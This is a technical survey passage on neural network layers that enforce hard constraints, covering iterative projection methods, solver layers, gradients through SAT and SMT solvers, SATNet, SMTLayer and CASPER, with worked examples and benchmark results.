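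Tightening the constraint by a margin fixes the problem. Suppose the layer aims for $y^2 \le 3.99$ and stops once $y^2$ exceeds that limit by no more than 0.005. The values are now 3, 2.165, 2.004 and 1.9975. The square of the last value is about 3.99004, so the layer stops inside the original set. This works for any inequality if the margin is at least as large as the tolerance. However, the margin excludes the feasible values between roughly 1.9975 and 2, and it can leave a thin feasible set empty. Equalities have no room for a margin, so an iterative solver can generally meet a curved equality only within a tolerance, unless the layer computes some outputs directly from the equations, as DC3 does.

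### HardNet++: damped steps

HardNet++ applies HardNet's formula to linearized constraints, with one change. The constraints have the form $b^l \le c(y) \le b^u$, and $r(y)$ lists the violations: the excess over an upper bound, minus any shortfall below a lower bound, and zero where a constraint holds. With $J$ for the Jacobian of $c$ at the current point, each iteration computes

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^\top (JJ^\top + \varepsilon I)^{-1}\, r(y_k).$$

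If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output can only move parallel to the boundaries of constraints that already hold. Those constraints then stay satisfied if their boundaries are flat, but if the boundaries are curved, the output may never reach the feasible set. A positive $\varepsilon$, the *damping*, lets the output move partly across these boundaries. It also keeps the matrix invertible when there are more constraints than outputs, which removes the limit that ruled out HardNet for three power stations.

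Goertzen and colleagues prove convergence for the total violation $V(y) = \tfrac12\|r(y)\|^2$. They assume that the constraints change no faster than a fixed rate and that the gradient of $V$ changes no faster than a rate $L$. They also assume the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, $\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V - V_{\min})$ for some $\mu > 0$, which rules out points where $V$ is flat but not at its minimum. If a feasible point exists and $\varepsilon$ is greater than $L/2$, each iteration shrinks $V$ by at least a fixed factor. They state that under these conditions "this procedure enforces nonlinear constraint satisfaction to arbitrary tolerance". This guarantee holds in the limit, so some violation may remain after any finite number of iterations.

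The experiment used 50 variables and 80 constraints to plan ten steps of motion for a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an elliptical obstacle. The flatness condition fails at the centre of the obstacle, where the obstacle constraint has zero gradient. If all the other constraints held, the solver would not move a position exactly there. The theorem's damping condition also fails, because the equation that links successive headings, $\phi_{k+1} - \phi_k - \Delta t\,\omega_k = 0$, alone makes $L$ at least 2. This means $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 1, but the experiment used 0.3.

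The theorem therefore does not cover these results, but the method still did well. Across 100 starting positions, with 500 iterations each, its plans had objective values 1.4% higher than IPOPT's on average. The obstacle measured about 2.1 by 2.8 units, and the plans violated the obstacle constraint by at most 0.006. They violated the equations of motion by at most 0.058. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, but it violated the obstacle constraint by up to 0.066, and its objective values were 13.6% higher than IPOPT's. A penalty-trained network violated the equations of motion by up to 0.21.

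### ENFORCE: repeated projection without a global guarantee

ENFORCE moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linearized equalities:

$$y \leftarrow y - B^\top (BB^\top)^{-1} c(x, y),$$

where $B$ is the Jacobian of the constraints with respect to the outputs. The layer repeats this step until the violation is below a chosen tolerance or it reaches a maximum number of steps. One step is enough if the constraints are linear in the output, even if they depend on the input in a complicated way.

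The convergence proof in *ENFORCE* for nonlinear equality constraints requires the constraints to be twice differentiable, with linearly independent gradients at some feasible point, and the network's raw output to be "sufficiently close" to that point. Nobody knows in advance how close the output must be for a given input. *ENFORCE* claims exact feasibility for linear constraints and feasibility "up to a specified tolerance" for nonlinear ones, and it states that "Global convergence from arbitrary initializations is not guaranteed". An earlier version of the paper had "exact" in its title, but the current version does not.

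To handle an inequality $g \le 0$, the layer adds a multiplier $\lambda$ and the *Fischer–Burmeister equation* $\sqrt{\lambda^2 + g^2} - \lambda + g = 0$. The equation holds exactly when $\lambda \ge 0$, $g \le 0$ and at least one of them is zero. The layer then treats this equation like any other equality, but adds a tiny constant under the root for numerical stability.

In a benchmark with 200 variables and 150 quadratic equalities, ENFORCE's constraint violations were zero to the two decimals reported, while a penalty-trained network's reached 79. ENFORCE's objective was about 6% worse than IPOPT's, but ENFORCE took 0.14 seconds and IPOPT took 3.4. On the chemical distillation model, ENFORCE's violations were below $10^{-7}$, compared with up to 0.003 for an unconstrained network. The unconstrained network predicted slightly better, with a mean squared error of $0.8 \times 10^{-7}$ compared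 with ENFORCE's $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

The stopping rule can use either the largest violation or the mean. One of the experiments used a threshold of $10^{-6}$ on the mean, so a single input could still violate the hard constraint by more than that. If the steps run out, the published algorithm returns the latest point without marking it as infeasible.

### DiffSlack: predicting how much room is left

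*DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) turns each inequality $g(p) \le 0$ into the equality $g(p) + s^2 = 0$. Since $s^2$ cannot be negative, any exact solution satisfies the inequality. The network predicts the slack variable $s$ along with the output $p$, and the layer corrects both with lightly damped, linearized steps similar to ENFORCE's.

For $y^2 \le 4$, the equality $y^2 + s^2 = 4$ describes a circle of radius 2. If the slack starts at zero, the layer repeats the earlier sequence and never enters the set. If the slack starts at 1 and the layer weights both variables equally, the values of $y$ are 3, 2.1 and 1.907, so $y$ enters the set on the second step. However, training fits $s^2$ to the margin by which a constraint already holds, which is zero for a violated constraint, so the network does not learn to predict the positive slack that helps here. The prediction is meant to give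 the solver a better starting point when most constraints already hold.

The method assumes that the feasible set is never empty and that the raw output starts near it. Because of the second assumption, Wang and his co-authors train the network with penalties before switching on the layer. The layer stops when no equality is off by more than 0.001, or after 50 steps, so even a successful run can leave a violation of up to 0.001.

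The test was to plan a car's path of 40 waypoints around eight obstacles, subject to 200 inequalities on collisions, curvature and spacing. Every scenario had at least one feasible path. On 20,000 test scenarios, DiffSlack found a collision-free path 93.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% for DC3, 84.1% for ENFORCE and 72.7% for a penalty-trained network. DiffSlack took about 0.1 seconds per path. Hybrid A\*, a conventional search method, succeeded in 98.8% of scenarios but took 12 seconds.

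Wang and colleagues show two kinds of failure. In one, the layer pushed waypoints out of an obstacle, which bent and stretched the path and created new violations that the remaining steps could not repair. In the other, the network chose a route through a cluster of obstacles where no feasible path existed. There was a feasible route elsewhere, but local corrections cannot move a path across an obstacle to reach it. Some collisions may also occur because the layer's constraints represent the car as three circles and smooth the obstacles, while the final test checked an exact rectangle.

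### If-then rules as unions of polyhedra

A rule such as "if the air is hot, run the chiller at 45% or more, or the fan at 75% or more" leaves a choice between two *polyhedra*, which are regions with flat sides. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) enforces such rules exactly by turning the choice into a linear program.

Suppose $y$ must lie between 0 and 10, with $y \le 3$ or $y \ge 7$, and the network outputs 4.5. The smallest convex set containing both allowed pieces, their convex hull, is the whole interval from 0 to 10, which includes the forbidden value 4.5. DisjunctiveNet therefore adds a second variable, $\eta \ge |y - 4.5|$, to each piece before taking the hull. The lowest points $(y, \eta)$ of the two pieces are then (3, 1.5) and (7, 2.5). The bottom edge of the hull joins these points, so minimizing $\eta$ gives $y = 3$, the nearest allowed value.

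The guarantee covers "every optimal extreme point", or every optimal corner of the hull. If the network outputs 5, every point on the edge from (3, 2) to (7, 2) is optimal. An interior-point solver could return the middle of that edge, $y = 5$, which breaks the rule. The simplex method returns a corner, and so does an interior-point method with a final step called crossover. The proof also requires bounded pieces and rules that do not contradict each other.

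When several rules apply, the layer must combine each alternative of one rule with each alternative of the others, so ten rules with two alternatives each give up to 1,024 combinations. Taking a separate hull for each rule and intersecting the hulls needs less computation, but it no longer guarantees that the output satisfies the rules. With the rules "$y \le 3$ or $y \ge 6$" and "$y \le 4$ or $y \ge 7$" and a raw output of 4.5, one optimal corner of the intersection is at $y = 5.5$, which breaks both rules.

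In a simulated cooling system with seven rules, the full version satisfied every rule on both test sets, including one with hotter and more humid conditions than in training. It took 29 milliseconds per input. In a separate stress test with ten active rules, the full version's linear program grew to 7,174 variables and 25,097 constraints, and each solution took 0.92 seconds. The faster version used 143 variables and took 8 milliseconds.

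Pal and Li also classified blood cells under marker-gene rules, some of which contradict each other. When the rules for a cell had no common solution, the layer returned the network's output unchanged. The main text reports 100% rule satisfaction for cells without contradictions, but the detailed results in the appendix show averages between 88% and 95%, so the 100% figure needs confirmation.

| Method | Main conditions | Guarantee | Output if it fails |
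|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet++ | A feasible point exists; total violation has no flat spots; enough damping | Any tolerance, given enough iterations | Latest point |
| ENFORCE | Independent constraint gradients; raw output close to the feasible set | Chosen tolerance; exact for equalities linear in the output | Latest point |
| DiffSlack | Feasible set never empty; raw output close to it | Chosen tolerance | Latest point |
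| DisjunctiveNet | Linear pieces; consistent rules; solver returns a corner | Exact, apart from rounding | Raw network output if the rules conflict |

### Inputs that make the solver fail

Many solver layers let the network compute the constraints as well as the objective. For example, a network may read a traffic sign and produce the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ of the equalities $Ax = b$. If the rows of $A$ become dependent, the matrix is *singular*, and a solver that needs to invert it may return NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined value. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who knows the network's weights can search for inputs that cause this. Layers whose constraints stay fixed, such as one for ordinary Sudoku, do not have this weakness.

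The *singular values* of $A$ measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions, and the smallest is zero when $A$ is singular. The defence raises every singular value below $\sigma_{\max}/B$ to that level, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value and $B$ is a chosen bound. The solver then uses the altered matrix $A'$.

Wong and colleagues tested this on a synthetic assignment problem with two matrix sizes, Sudoku puzzles whose regions the network had to read from an image, and speed planning for a car. The table gives the success rate of their most effective search, followed by performance on ordinary test data. The ranges cover values of $B$ from 2 to 200.

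| Task | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended | Test result, undefended | Test result, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, 40 × 50 matrix | 100% | 0% | Loss 25.0 | Loss 9.1 to 23.4 |
| Assignment, 50 × 50 matrix | 98% | 0% | Loss 4.4 | Loss 3.9 to 11.5 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100% | 0% | 91% of cells correct | 93% to 96% correct |
| Speed planning | 100% | 0% | Loss 7,929 | Loss 6.6 to 1,382 |

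The defence stopped every attack and often improved ordinary performance, perhaps because it made the gradients more stable. The very high loss in speed planning probably comes from one or two bad training runs out of 30, since the standard deviation was about 38,600.

However, the defended layer satisfies $A'x = b$ rather than $Ax = b$. Suppose one equality is $0.001x = 0.005$, so that $x$ must be 5, and the largest singular value of the matrix is 1. With $B = 100$, the defence replaces 0.001 with 0.01, and the layer returns 0.5. Wong and colleagues bound the relative difference between the two solutions by $\kappa(A)/B$, where $\kappa(A)$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. For a singular matrix this ratio is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee in the case the defence was designed for. The experiments measured undefined outputs and task performance, but not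 violations of the original equalities.

When a constraint is hard, an undefined value is safer than a wrong number in one respect, because any program can detect it. Wong and colleagues object that replacing the undefined value with a default action may not be safe either, since the safest action for a car on a motorway depends on the surrounding traffic. Their objection is a good reason to prepare a fallback for each situation, but a solution to altered constraints has not been shown to be safe in that traffic either.

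HardNet++ and ENFORCE also alter a matrix to keep it invertible, but they use the altered matrix only to choose the next step. They measure the remaining violation against the original constraints, so a poor step slows them down but doesn't change the constraints they enforce.

### Checking the answer instead of trusting the solver

Some failures come from the software. Wong and colleagues found that qpth, the solver library they used for OptNet layers, returned a value without warning when the inequalities had no solution. CVXPY correctly reported the same problem as infeasible. Wong and colleagues also confirmed that standard routines for linear equations in PyTorch and TensorFlow could return badly wrong answers for singular matrices. These tests used versions from 2021, and later releases may behave differently.

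Rounding also limits how precisely a constraint can be met. Neural networks often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 8 apart near 100 million, so a schedule in watts cannot match a demand of about 100 megawatts to the last watt. *ENFORCE* describes 32-bit rounding errors that make one of its matrix calculations fail outright, which is why it needs the altered matrix.

A separate checker can catch all of these errors without examining the solver. It substitutes the proposed output into the original constraints and rejects it if any fails. Every ordinary floating-point number is an exact fraction, so the checker can evaluate linear and polynomial constraints without rounding. For $y^2 \le 4$, it rejects 2.00001 and accepts 1.9975. It also rejects undefined values. Constraints with sines or cosines require guaranteed upper and lower bounds instead of exact values. The guarantee depends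 only on the checker being correct, and a checker is far simpler than a solver.

A claim that no solution exists needs a different kind of evidence, called a *certificate*. By Farkas' lemma, linear inequalities $Ax \le b$ have no solution exactly when some list of nonnegative weights $w$ satisfies $A^\top w = 0$ and $b^\top w < 0$. If demand on the two 60-megawatt power stations is 130 megawatts, the constraints include $y_1 \le 60$, $y_2 \le 60$ and $-y_1 - y_2 \le -130$. Adding them with weights of 1 gives $0 \le -10$, which is impossible. Anyone can check the weights by doing this addition, even if finding them took a lot of computation.

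SAT solvers can also provide certificates by recording the clauses they derive. For the earlier unsatisfiable clauses in $b$, $d$ and $e$, the record would be $e$ and then $\lnot e$. A small program can check both steps and the resulting contradiction. For if-then rules with linear pieces, one Farkas certificate for each combination of alternatives is enough, though there may be very many combinations.

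The iterative methods for curved constraints provide no such certificate, so when HardNet++, ENFORCE or DiffSlack stops at an infeasible point, a feasible one may still exist. An exact collision check would have rejected about 1,240 of DiffSlack's 20,000 paths, all from scenarios that had a solution. The car could then pass those cases to a slower planner such as Hybrid A\*, if it can wait 12 seconds.

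## Training through SAT, SMT and other discrete solvers

Suppose a planner must choose between two roads, A and B, and a neural network estimates from a map that A costs 5 and B costs 6. The solver picks A. It still picks A if the estimate for A rises to 5.9, but switches to B just above 6. The answer is a *piecewise constant* function of the costs, so its gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Backpropagation multiplies the training signal by this zero gradient, so no signal reaches the layers before the solver.

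*Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the gradient exists almost everywhere but is useless. Linear programs have the same defect even though their variables are continuous. *Learning with Combinatorial Optimization Layers* (Dalle, Baty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the optimum usually lies at a corner of the feasible set and stays there as the costs change, until another corner becomes better. One could estimate a slope by making a larger change to each cost in turn, but for a map with 900 squares this would take about 900 extra solver calls per training example.

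### A substitute gradient for an unmodified solver

The method of Vlastelica and colleagues works for any solver that minimizes a linear cost $w \cdot y$ over a finite set of feasible answers $y$. In the road example, $y = (1, 0)$ stands for A and $y = (0, 1)$ for B. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The backward pass calls the solver once more, with altered costs:

$$w' = w + \lambda g, \qquad y' = \text{solver}(w'), \qquad \text{gradient with respect to } w = \frac{y' - y}{\lambda}.$$

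Suppose the correct road is B and the loss counts the wrong entries of $y$. Then $g = (1, -1)$. With $\lambda = 2$ the altered costs are (7, 4), the solver picks B, and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). A step against this gradient correctly raises the estimate for A and lowers the one for B.

This is the exact gradient of a function that approximates the loss. The true loss is 0 when B has a lower cost than A and jumps to 2 when B has a higher cost. The approximation rises linearly, from 0 when the two costs are equal to 2 when B's cost is $2\lambda$ higher. With $\lambda = 2$, a cost difference of 1 is on the slope, so the gradient is nonzero. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the slope ends at a difference of 0.5, so the second solver call returns A again and the gradient is zero. Vlastelica and colleagues used values of about 10 to 20 and found that the exact choice mattered little. In this example,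 the gradient is also zero when B's cost is even slightly lower than A's, so training does not push the network towards a clear margin.

The forward pass uses the original solver, so the path is guaranteed to be feasible if the solver finishes. A poor choice of $\lambda$ can harm training but not feasibility. The path may still be a bad one if the network predicts the terrain incorrectly.

The guarantee also requires the constraints to be fixed, as they are here, because the network supplies only costs. If a delivery planner also had to predict capacity, a wrong prediction could lead the solver to a plan that exceeds the real limit. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025) notes that relatively few papers in its field try to predict constraint parameters. CombOptNet does, and it builds its substitute gradient from the distances between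 the solution and the constraints.

Vlastelica and colleagues tested their method on terrain maps from the game Warcraft II. The training data were 10,000 maps, each marked with the path of lowest total difficulty, and the network had to learn from these paths alone how difficult each kind of terrain is to cross. Combined with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, it found a path of lowest difficulty on 96.0% of new 12 × 12 maps and 94.0% of new 30 × 30 maps. ResNet-18, an image network trained to output the path directly, did so on 23.0% and 0%.

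In another test, the input was a set of national flags and the output was the shortest round trip through the countries' capitals. With 40 flags there are about $10^{46}$ possible tours, and the combined system found the shortest 96.7% of the time. The network had inferred roughly where the capitals were. In both tasks, the solver handled the hard combinatorial problem and the network learned only to interpret the images.

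### Averaging over noise

Perturbation methods obtain a gradient by adding random noise to the costs, calling the solver many times and averaging the answers. If the noise on each road has a standard deviation of 1, the solver picks road A about 76% of the time when A costs 5 and B costs 6, so the average answer is (0.76, 0.24). Raising the cost of A to 5.1 lowers its share to about 74%. Because the average changes smoothly with the costs, its gradient can be used to train the network.

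Adding noise can make a cost negative, which Dijkstra's algorithm cannot handle, so Dalle and colleagues instead multiply the costs by random factors that preserve their signs. Regularization, an alternative to noise, adds a smooth convex term to the objective and optimizes over the convex hull of the feasible answers, so the optimum shifts gradually as the costs change.

The training loss can use an average such as (0.76, 0.24), but that average doesn't correspond to a road. To keep the guarantee, a deployed system has to output the answer from a single solver call.

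Dalle and colleagues also trained a network on the Warcraft maps without showing it any correct paths. They scored each proposed path by its true cost, which was known during training. The network had tens of thousands of weights, whereas the models in earlier attempts they knew of had fewer than 100.

Most of this work assumes a solver that finds the true optimum, but such a solver may be too slow for large scheduling problems. *Regularized Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) replaces that solver with a local search, which repeatedly re-optimizes part of an existing solution. With added randomness, the search samples feasible solutions, which are used to estimate the gradient. The samples may be far from optimal, but they all satisfy the constraints.

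### SATNet: a smooth approximation of the solver

Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, replaced the discrete solver with one that has useful derivatives. SATNet's starting point is MAXSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. It represents each true-or-false variable $i$ by a vector $v_i$ of length 1, and it fixes one further vector, $v_\top$, as the direction of truth. A variable whose vector points along $v_\top$ is true, one that points the opposite way is false, and anything between is a probability. The layer then solves a *semidefinite relaxation* of MAXSAT:

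$$\min_{v} \ \sum_{i,j} (s_i \cdot s_j)\,(v_i \cdot v_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v_i\| = 1.$$

The vector $s_i$ has one entry per clause: 1 if the variable appears in the clause, −1 if it appears negated and 0 if it is absent. The truth direction gets −1 in every clause. A negative product $s_i \cdot s_j$ pulls two vectors together, and a positive one pushes them apart. The solver updates one unknown vector at a time:

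$$v_i = -\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j \ne i} (s_i \cdot s_j)\, v_j.$$

The single clause $\lnot a \lor b$, or "if $a$ then $b$", has entries −1 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and −1 for the truth direction. If $a$ is true, then $v_a = v_\top$ and $g_b = -2v_\top$, so $v_b = v_\top$ and $b$ is true. If $a$ is false, the two terms cancel and nothing determines $b$, which is right because either value satisfies the clause. If $a$ has probability ½, its vector is perpendicular to $v_\top$, and $v_b$ settles halfway between them, at 45 degrees from $v_\top$. SATNet converts this angle to a probability of 0.75. At test time it can round that to true, or it can cut the space with a random plane and call a variable true if its vector falls on the same side as $v_\top$. It repeats the cut several times and keeps the best result.

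For the backward pass, Wang, Donti and colleagues differentiate the equations that hold once the updates have converged, much as OptNet differentiates the KKT conditions. This gives gradients for the inputs and for the entries of $s$, the layer's trainable weights. SATNet therefore learns its clauses from examples, and after training the entries are decimals rather than 1, −1 and 0.

The best-known result is on 9 × 9 Sudoku, with the digits given as symbols rather than images. SATNet trained on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions without being given the rules. After just under three hours on one GPU, it solved 98.3% of 1,000 new puzzles, and it did equally well when a fixed shuffle of the input removed the board's layout. The better of two convolutional networks solved 15.1% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the shuffled ones. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*,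 Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) repeated the symbolic experiment from ten random starting points and averaged 97.6%, but found that SATNet failed on images of puzzles unless it had labels for the digits.

SATNet's 2019 result was impressive as learning, but it does not guarantee that the network's outputs follow the rules of Sudoku. SATNet estimates the rules and then solves only a relaxation of its estimate. *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) separated these two sources of error by inserting the true rules of 4 × 4 Sudoku as clauses. SATNet then solved only 53.95% of the test puzzles, compared with 99.89% after learning from examples. The learned weights evidently compensate for weaknesses in the approximate solver.

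Li and colleagues also found a case where the relaxation does not capture the rule at all. Four clauses can state that one bit is the parity of two others, but the product $s_i \cdot s_j$ across those clauses is zero for every pair of different variables, so the objective is the same for all assignments. SATNet can still learn parity, because training can find other weights.

Part of the 98.3% also came from a hand-coded rule in the original test that forced each cell to contain exactly one digit. When Li and colleagues removed this rule and rounded every variable separately, accuracy on 9 × 9 puzzles was 88.3%. They then translated the learned weights into explicit weighted clauses and gave these to an exact solver, which reached 100% on 4 × 4 puzzles. They also verified that the 4 × 4 clauses gave the right answer for every puzzle with a unique solution. For 9 × 9 puzzles, the translation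 produced hundreds of thousands of clauses, and the solvers could neither verify them nor find a counterexample within hours.

A relaxation does not compromise correctness if an exact solver produces the final answer. *GaloisSAT* (2026) uses gradients on a GPU to search for promising values of the variables in a given formula. It passes the most confident values to conventional clause-learning solvers, which complete the search, and uses the least confident ones to divide the work of proving that no solution exists. Because it treats each formula separately and learns nothing from training data, it can speed up a solver but cannot replace SATNet.

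### SMTLayer: finding the symbols that caused the error

In *Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2023), Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues keep both an exact solver and hand-written rules. Their SMTLayer has no trainable weights. A designer writes a formula $\phi(z, y)$ that relates input symbols $z$ to outputs $y$, and the network below the layer produces one number per symbol. The layer treats positive numbers as true and negative ones as false, and the SMT solver Z3 finds a $y$ that makes the formula true. The formula can use any data type the solver supports, but $z$ and $y$ must be Boolean.

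The backward pass uses the solver to find which symbols are incompatible with the correct output. For example, suppose the rule is $y = z_1 \land z_2$, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network outputs 2 and −0.5, so $z = (1, 0)$ and the solver returns $y = 0$, but the target is $y = 1$.

1. Because the outputs have only two possible values, the sign of the loss gradient reveals the target, here $y = 1$.
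2. The solver receives the rule together with $y = 1$, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and reports that they contradict each other.
3. It also returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of input values that is enough to cause the contradiction and from which nothing can be removed. The core is $\{z_2 = 0\}$, since $z_2 = 0$ rules out $y = 1$ whatever $z_1$ is.
4. The layer sends back a gradient that moves $z_2$ towards 1. The gradient for $z_1$ is zero.

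With the usual loss for true-or-false outputs, the gradient for $z_2$ is about −0.62. A gradient step of size 1 would raise $z_2$ from −0.5 to 0.12, which the layer treats as true, making the output correct. In practice, training updates the network's weights, which changes $z_2$ indirectly.

The core does not always identify the mistake. If $z = (1, 1)$ and the target is 0, the core contains both symbols, so the layer pushes both towards 0 although only one need be wrong. For such cases, Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues offer a second backward pass based on *MaxSMT*, which finds the set of conditions with the largest total weight that can all hold together. *Learning Modulo Theories* (Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives the full algorithm, which weights each symbol by the network's confidence, keeps the heaviest set compatible with the target and flips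 the rest. In this example it would flip only the symbol with the lower confidence, which is a sensible guess but may be wrong.

*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks that predict solutions to SAT formulas. A formula may have many solutions, and training towards one fixed solution penalizes a network that finds another. A MaxSAT solver therefore looks for the solution closest to the network's current prediction, and that solution becomes the training target.

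A convergence theorem for the MaxSMT backward pass shows that training gets as close as desired to the best available network, in a number of steps that grows as the square of the required precision. The theorem assumes that each correct output is compatible with exactly one set of symbols, so the solver can recover the missing labels and training proceeds as if someone had supplied them. Adding two digits breaks this assumption, because eight different pairs add up to 7. The theorem also assumes that the learning problem is convex, which rules out ordinary deep networks.

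SMTLayer's guarantee depends on the version of its forward pass. The plain version returns a $y$ that satisfies the formula together with the network's symbols, or a vector of zeros if no such $y$ exists. Since true is 1 and false is −1, the surrounding program can easily detect zeros and treat them as a refusal. For example, if a network reads two 5s in the same row of a Sudoku, the layer returns zeros.

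The MaxSMT forward pass drops the symbols predicted with the least confidence until the rest satisfy the formula. Fredrikson and colleagues describe its output as "valid, although not necessarily correct". For the misread Sudoku, it would drop one of the 5s and return a board that obeys every rule but may solve a different puzzle. This would be dangerous in the refund example. If the network read that someone had paid a refund of over 100 without a manager's approval, the layer would remove the contradiction by changing the least certain of these readings, possibly to "approved". The plain version is safer for a hard constraint on real actions.

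### What SMTLayer learned, and from how much data

Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues compared SMTLayer with SATNet and with Scallop, a logic-programming system that considers only the most likely proofs. SMTLayer was trained without labels for individual symbols. The table gives test accuracy and, in brackets, training time per pass through the data. SATNet's 63.2% on Sudoku images comes from its original test. Chang and colleagues found that labels for the digits had leaked into training in that test.

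| Task | SMTLayer | SATNet | Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two handwritten digits, trained on equal pairs only | 98.1% (75 s) | 10.0% (31 s) | 33.7% (96 s) |
| The same, trained on all pairs | 98.5% (76 s) | 96.7% (34 s) | 98.6% (97 s) |
| Solving $ax + b = c$, network sees one symbol at a time | 98.2% (168 s) | 19.6% (80 s) | 18.7% (603 s) |
| The same, network sees the whole equation | 25.4% (127 s) | 18.6% (53 s) | 21.3% (636 s) |
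| Finding the liar from three sentences | 86.1% (29 s) | 84.6% (3 s) | Cannot express the rules |
| Sudoku from images, 10% of the training data | 66.0% (136 s) | 0% (10 s) | Not implemented |
| Sudoku from images, all training data | 79.1% (1,199 s) | 63.2% (87 s) | Not implemented |

The first row tests *covariate shift*, a change in the inputs between training and use. The networks were trained only on pairs such as 3 + 3 and tested on every pair. SMTLayer's accuracy hardly dropped, because it was given the rule for addition and its network only had to recognize digits. Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues inspected the symbols and found that SMTLayer's network had about 99% of them right and Scallop's about half.

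The equation task shows when this advantage disappears. In training, $a$ and $b$ were always equal and $x$ was always odd. A network that saw each symbol separately could not pick up these patterns. One that saw the whole equation did, and its accuracy fell to 25.4%, even though the solver applied the correct rule in both cases.

On the Sudoku images, SMTLayer trained on a tenth of the data beat SATNet trained on all of it. Each training pass took longer, but SMTLayer needed only 20 passes, or about 45 minutes, while SATNet took 100 passes and well over two hours. Nearly all of SMTLayer's remaining errors probably came from misreading digits. The boards contained 36 given digits on average, so reading 99.4% of them correctly would produce a score of about 79%. The paper's text and its table caption differ on which forward pass was used in testing, so it is unclear whether the wrong boards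 were zeros or valid solutions to misread puzzles.

When the digits are given as symbols, Z3 solves every puzzle in the same test set in about 0.05 seconds each, with no training. But Z3 runs on CPUs, so SMTLayer cannot fully use a GPU.

### Larger problems in 2026

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) does most of the logical work before training. Its layer handles variables with several possible values and fixes them one at a time in a chosen order. Early choices could therefore leave no allowed value for a later variable. For example, if valve C must be closed when pump A runs and open when pump B runs, starting both pumps leaves no allowed setting for the valve. To prevent this, CASPER works backwards through the order in advance and derives the missing rule that A and B must not both run.

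At run time, the layer gives each variable the most probable value that the rules still allow. If the network's first choice is forbidden, the layer adjusts the probabilities just enough to make an allowed value the most probable. For example, if the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and only the first value is allowed, the layer might return 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. The adjusted probabilities vary smoothly with the network's output as long as the chosen value stays the same, so they can carry a gradient. However, the adjustment makes some probabilities nearly equal, and the gradient for the differences between them is zero. Konathala and colleagues restore this gradient by penalizing the size of the adjustment.

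Every output satisfies the rules if the rules are consistent, but choosing one variable at a time can produce a poor combination. Suppose the rules forbid running pumps A and B together, and the network gives A a probability of 0.55 of running and B 0.95. If the layer decides A first, it starts A and must keep B off, a combination with a probability of about 0.03. Running only B has a probability of about 0.43.

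The same weakness may explain the results on 30 × 30 Warcraft maps. CASPER produced a valid path every time, compared with 6.4% of the time for a plain ResNet-18. The three exact methods in the comparison exceeded the limit of 5 seconds per training example. But only 12.1% of CASPER's paths had the lowest total terrain cost, far below the 94.0% that Vlastelica and colleagues reached with Dijkstra's algorithm. Konathala and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because in them the network predicts terrain costs and a solver finds the path. That approach appears to work much better for problems that have a fast dedicated solver.

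Training through the layer also contributed little. When Konathala and colleagues added CASPER to an already trained network, 11.5% of the paths were optimal, compared with 12.1% when they trained the two together. On 12 × 12 maps, the figures were 78.3% and 78.7%. When they trained with the layer and then removed it, the share of valid paths on the larger maps dropped to 9.4%.

CASPER's largest test was adding 1,024 handwritten digits, and each training pass took about four minutes. The other exact methods had already timed out at 16 digits. CASPER's outputs satisfied the rules of addition, but the sum is still usually wrong if any digits are misread, and a digit reader that is right 99.5% of the time would read all 1,024 correctly only about 0.6% of the time.

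The preparation step limits which rules CASPER can handle, because its worst-case time grows as $k^{w+1}$. Here $k$ is the largest number of values per variable, and $w$, the *conflict width*, measures how many earlier variables can restrict a later one. Each Sudoku cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so $w$ is at least 20 in any order, and $k^{w+1}$ is at least $9^{21}$, or about $10^{20}$. This may be why Konathala and colleagues enforced the Sudoku rule on each row, column and box separately, which does not ensure that a board satisfies all 27 constraints at once. With CASPER, the neural part of their system completed 66.0% of boards correctly, compared with 25.2% for the best approximate method. Adding a conventional logic solver at the end raised CASPER's result to 84.7%.

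## Restricting a network's output distribution by logic

CASPER chooses one variable at a time, so an early choice can lead to an improbable combination. A layer can avoid this by working with complete outputs. It gives probability zero to every output that breaks the rules, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) uses the example of a network that labels road users in images. One rule is that anyone who is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Suppose the network treats the labels as independent and gives "crossing" a probability of 0.9, "pedestrian" 0.2 and "cyclist" 0.1. The only forbidden combination, crossing while being neither, has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The seven allowed combinations have a total probability of 0.352. Dividing their probabilities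 by 0.352, so that they sum to 1, lowers the probability of "crossing" from 0.9 to about 0.716 and raises that of "pedestrian" from 0.2 to about 0.568.

The layer must then output a whole combination of labels, because rounding each label separately can violate the constraint. If "pedestrian" and "cyclist" both start at 0.15, renormalization leaves "crossing" at 0.71 and the other two at 0.43 each. Rounding these separately would give a road user who is crossing but is neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist, which the constraint forbids.

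### Zero probability or a penalty

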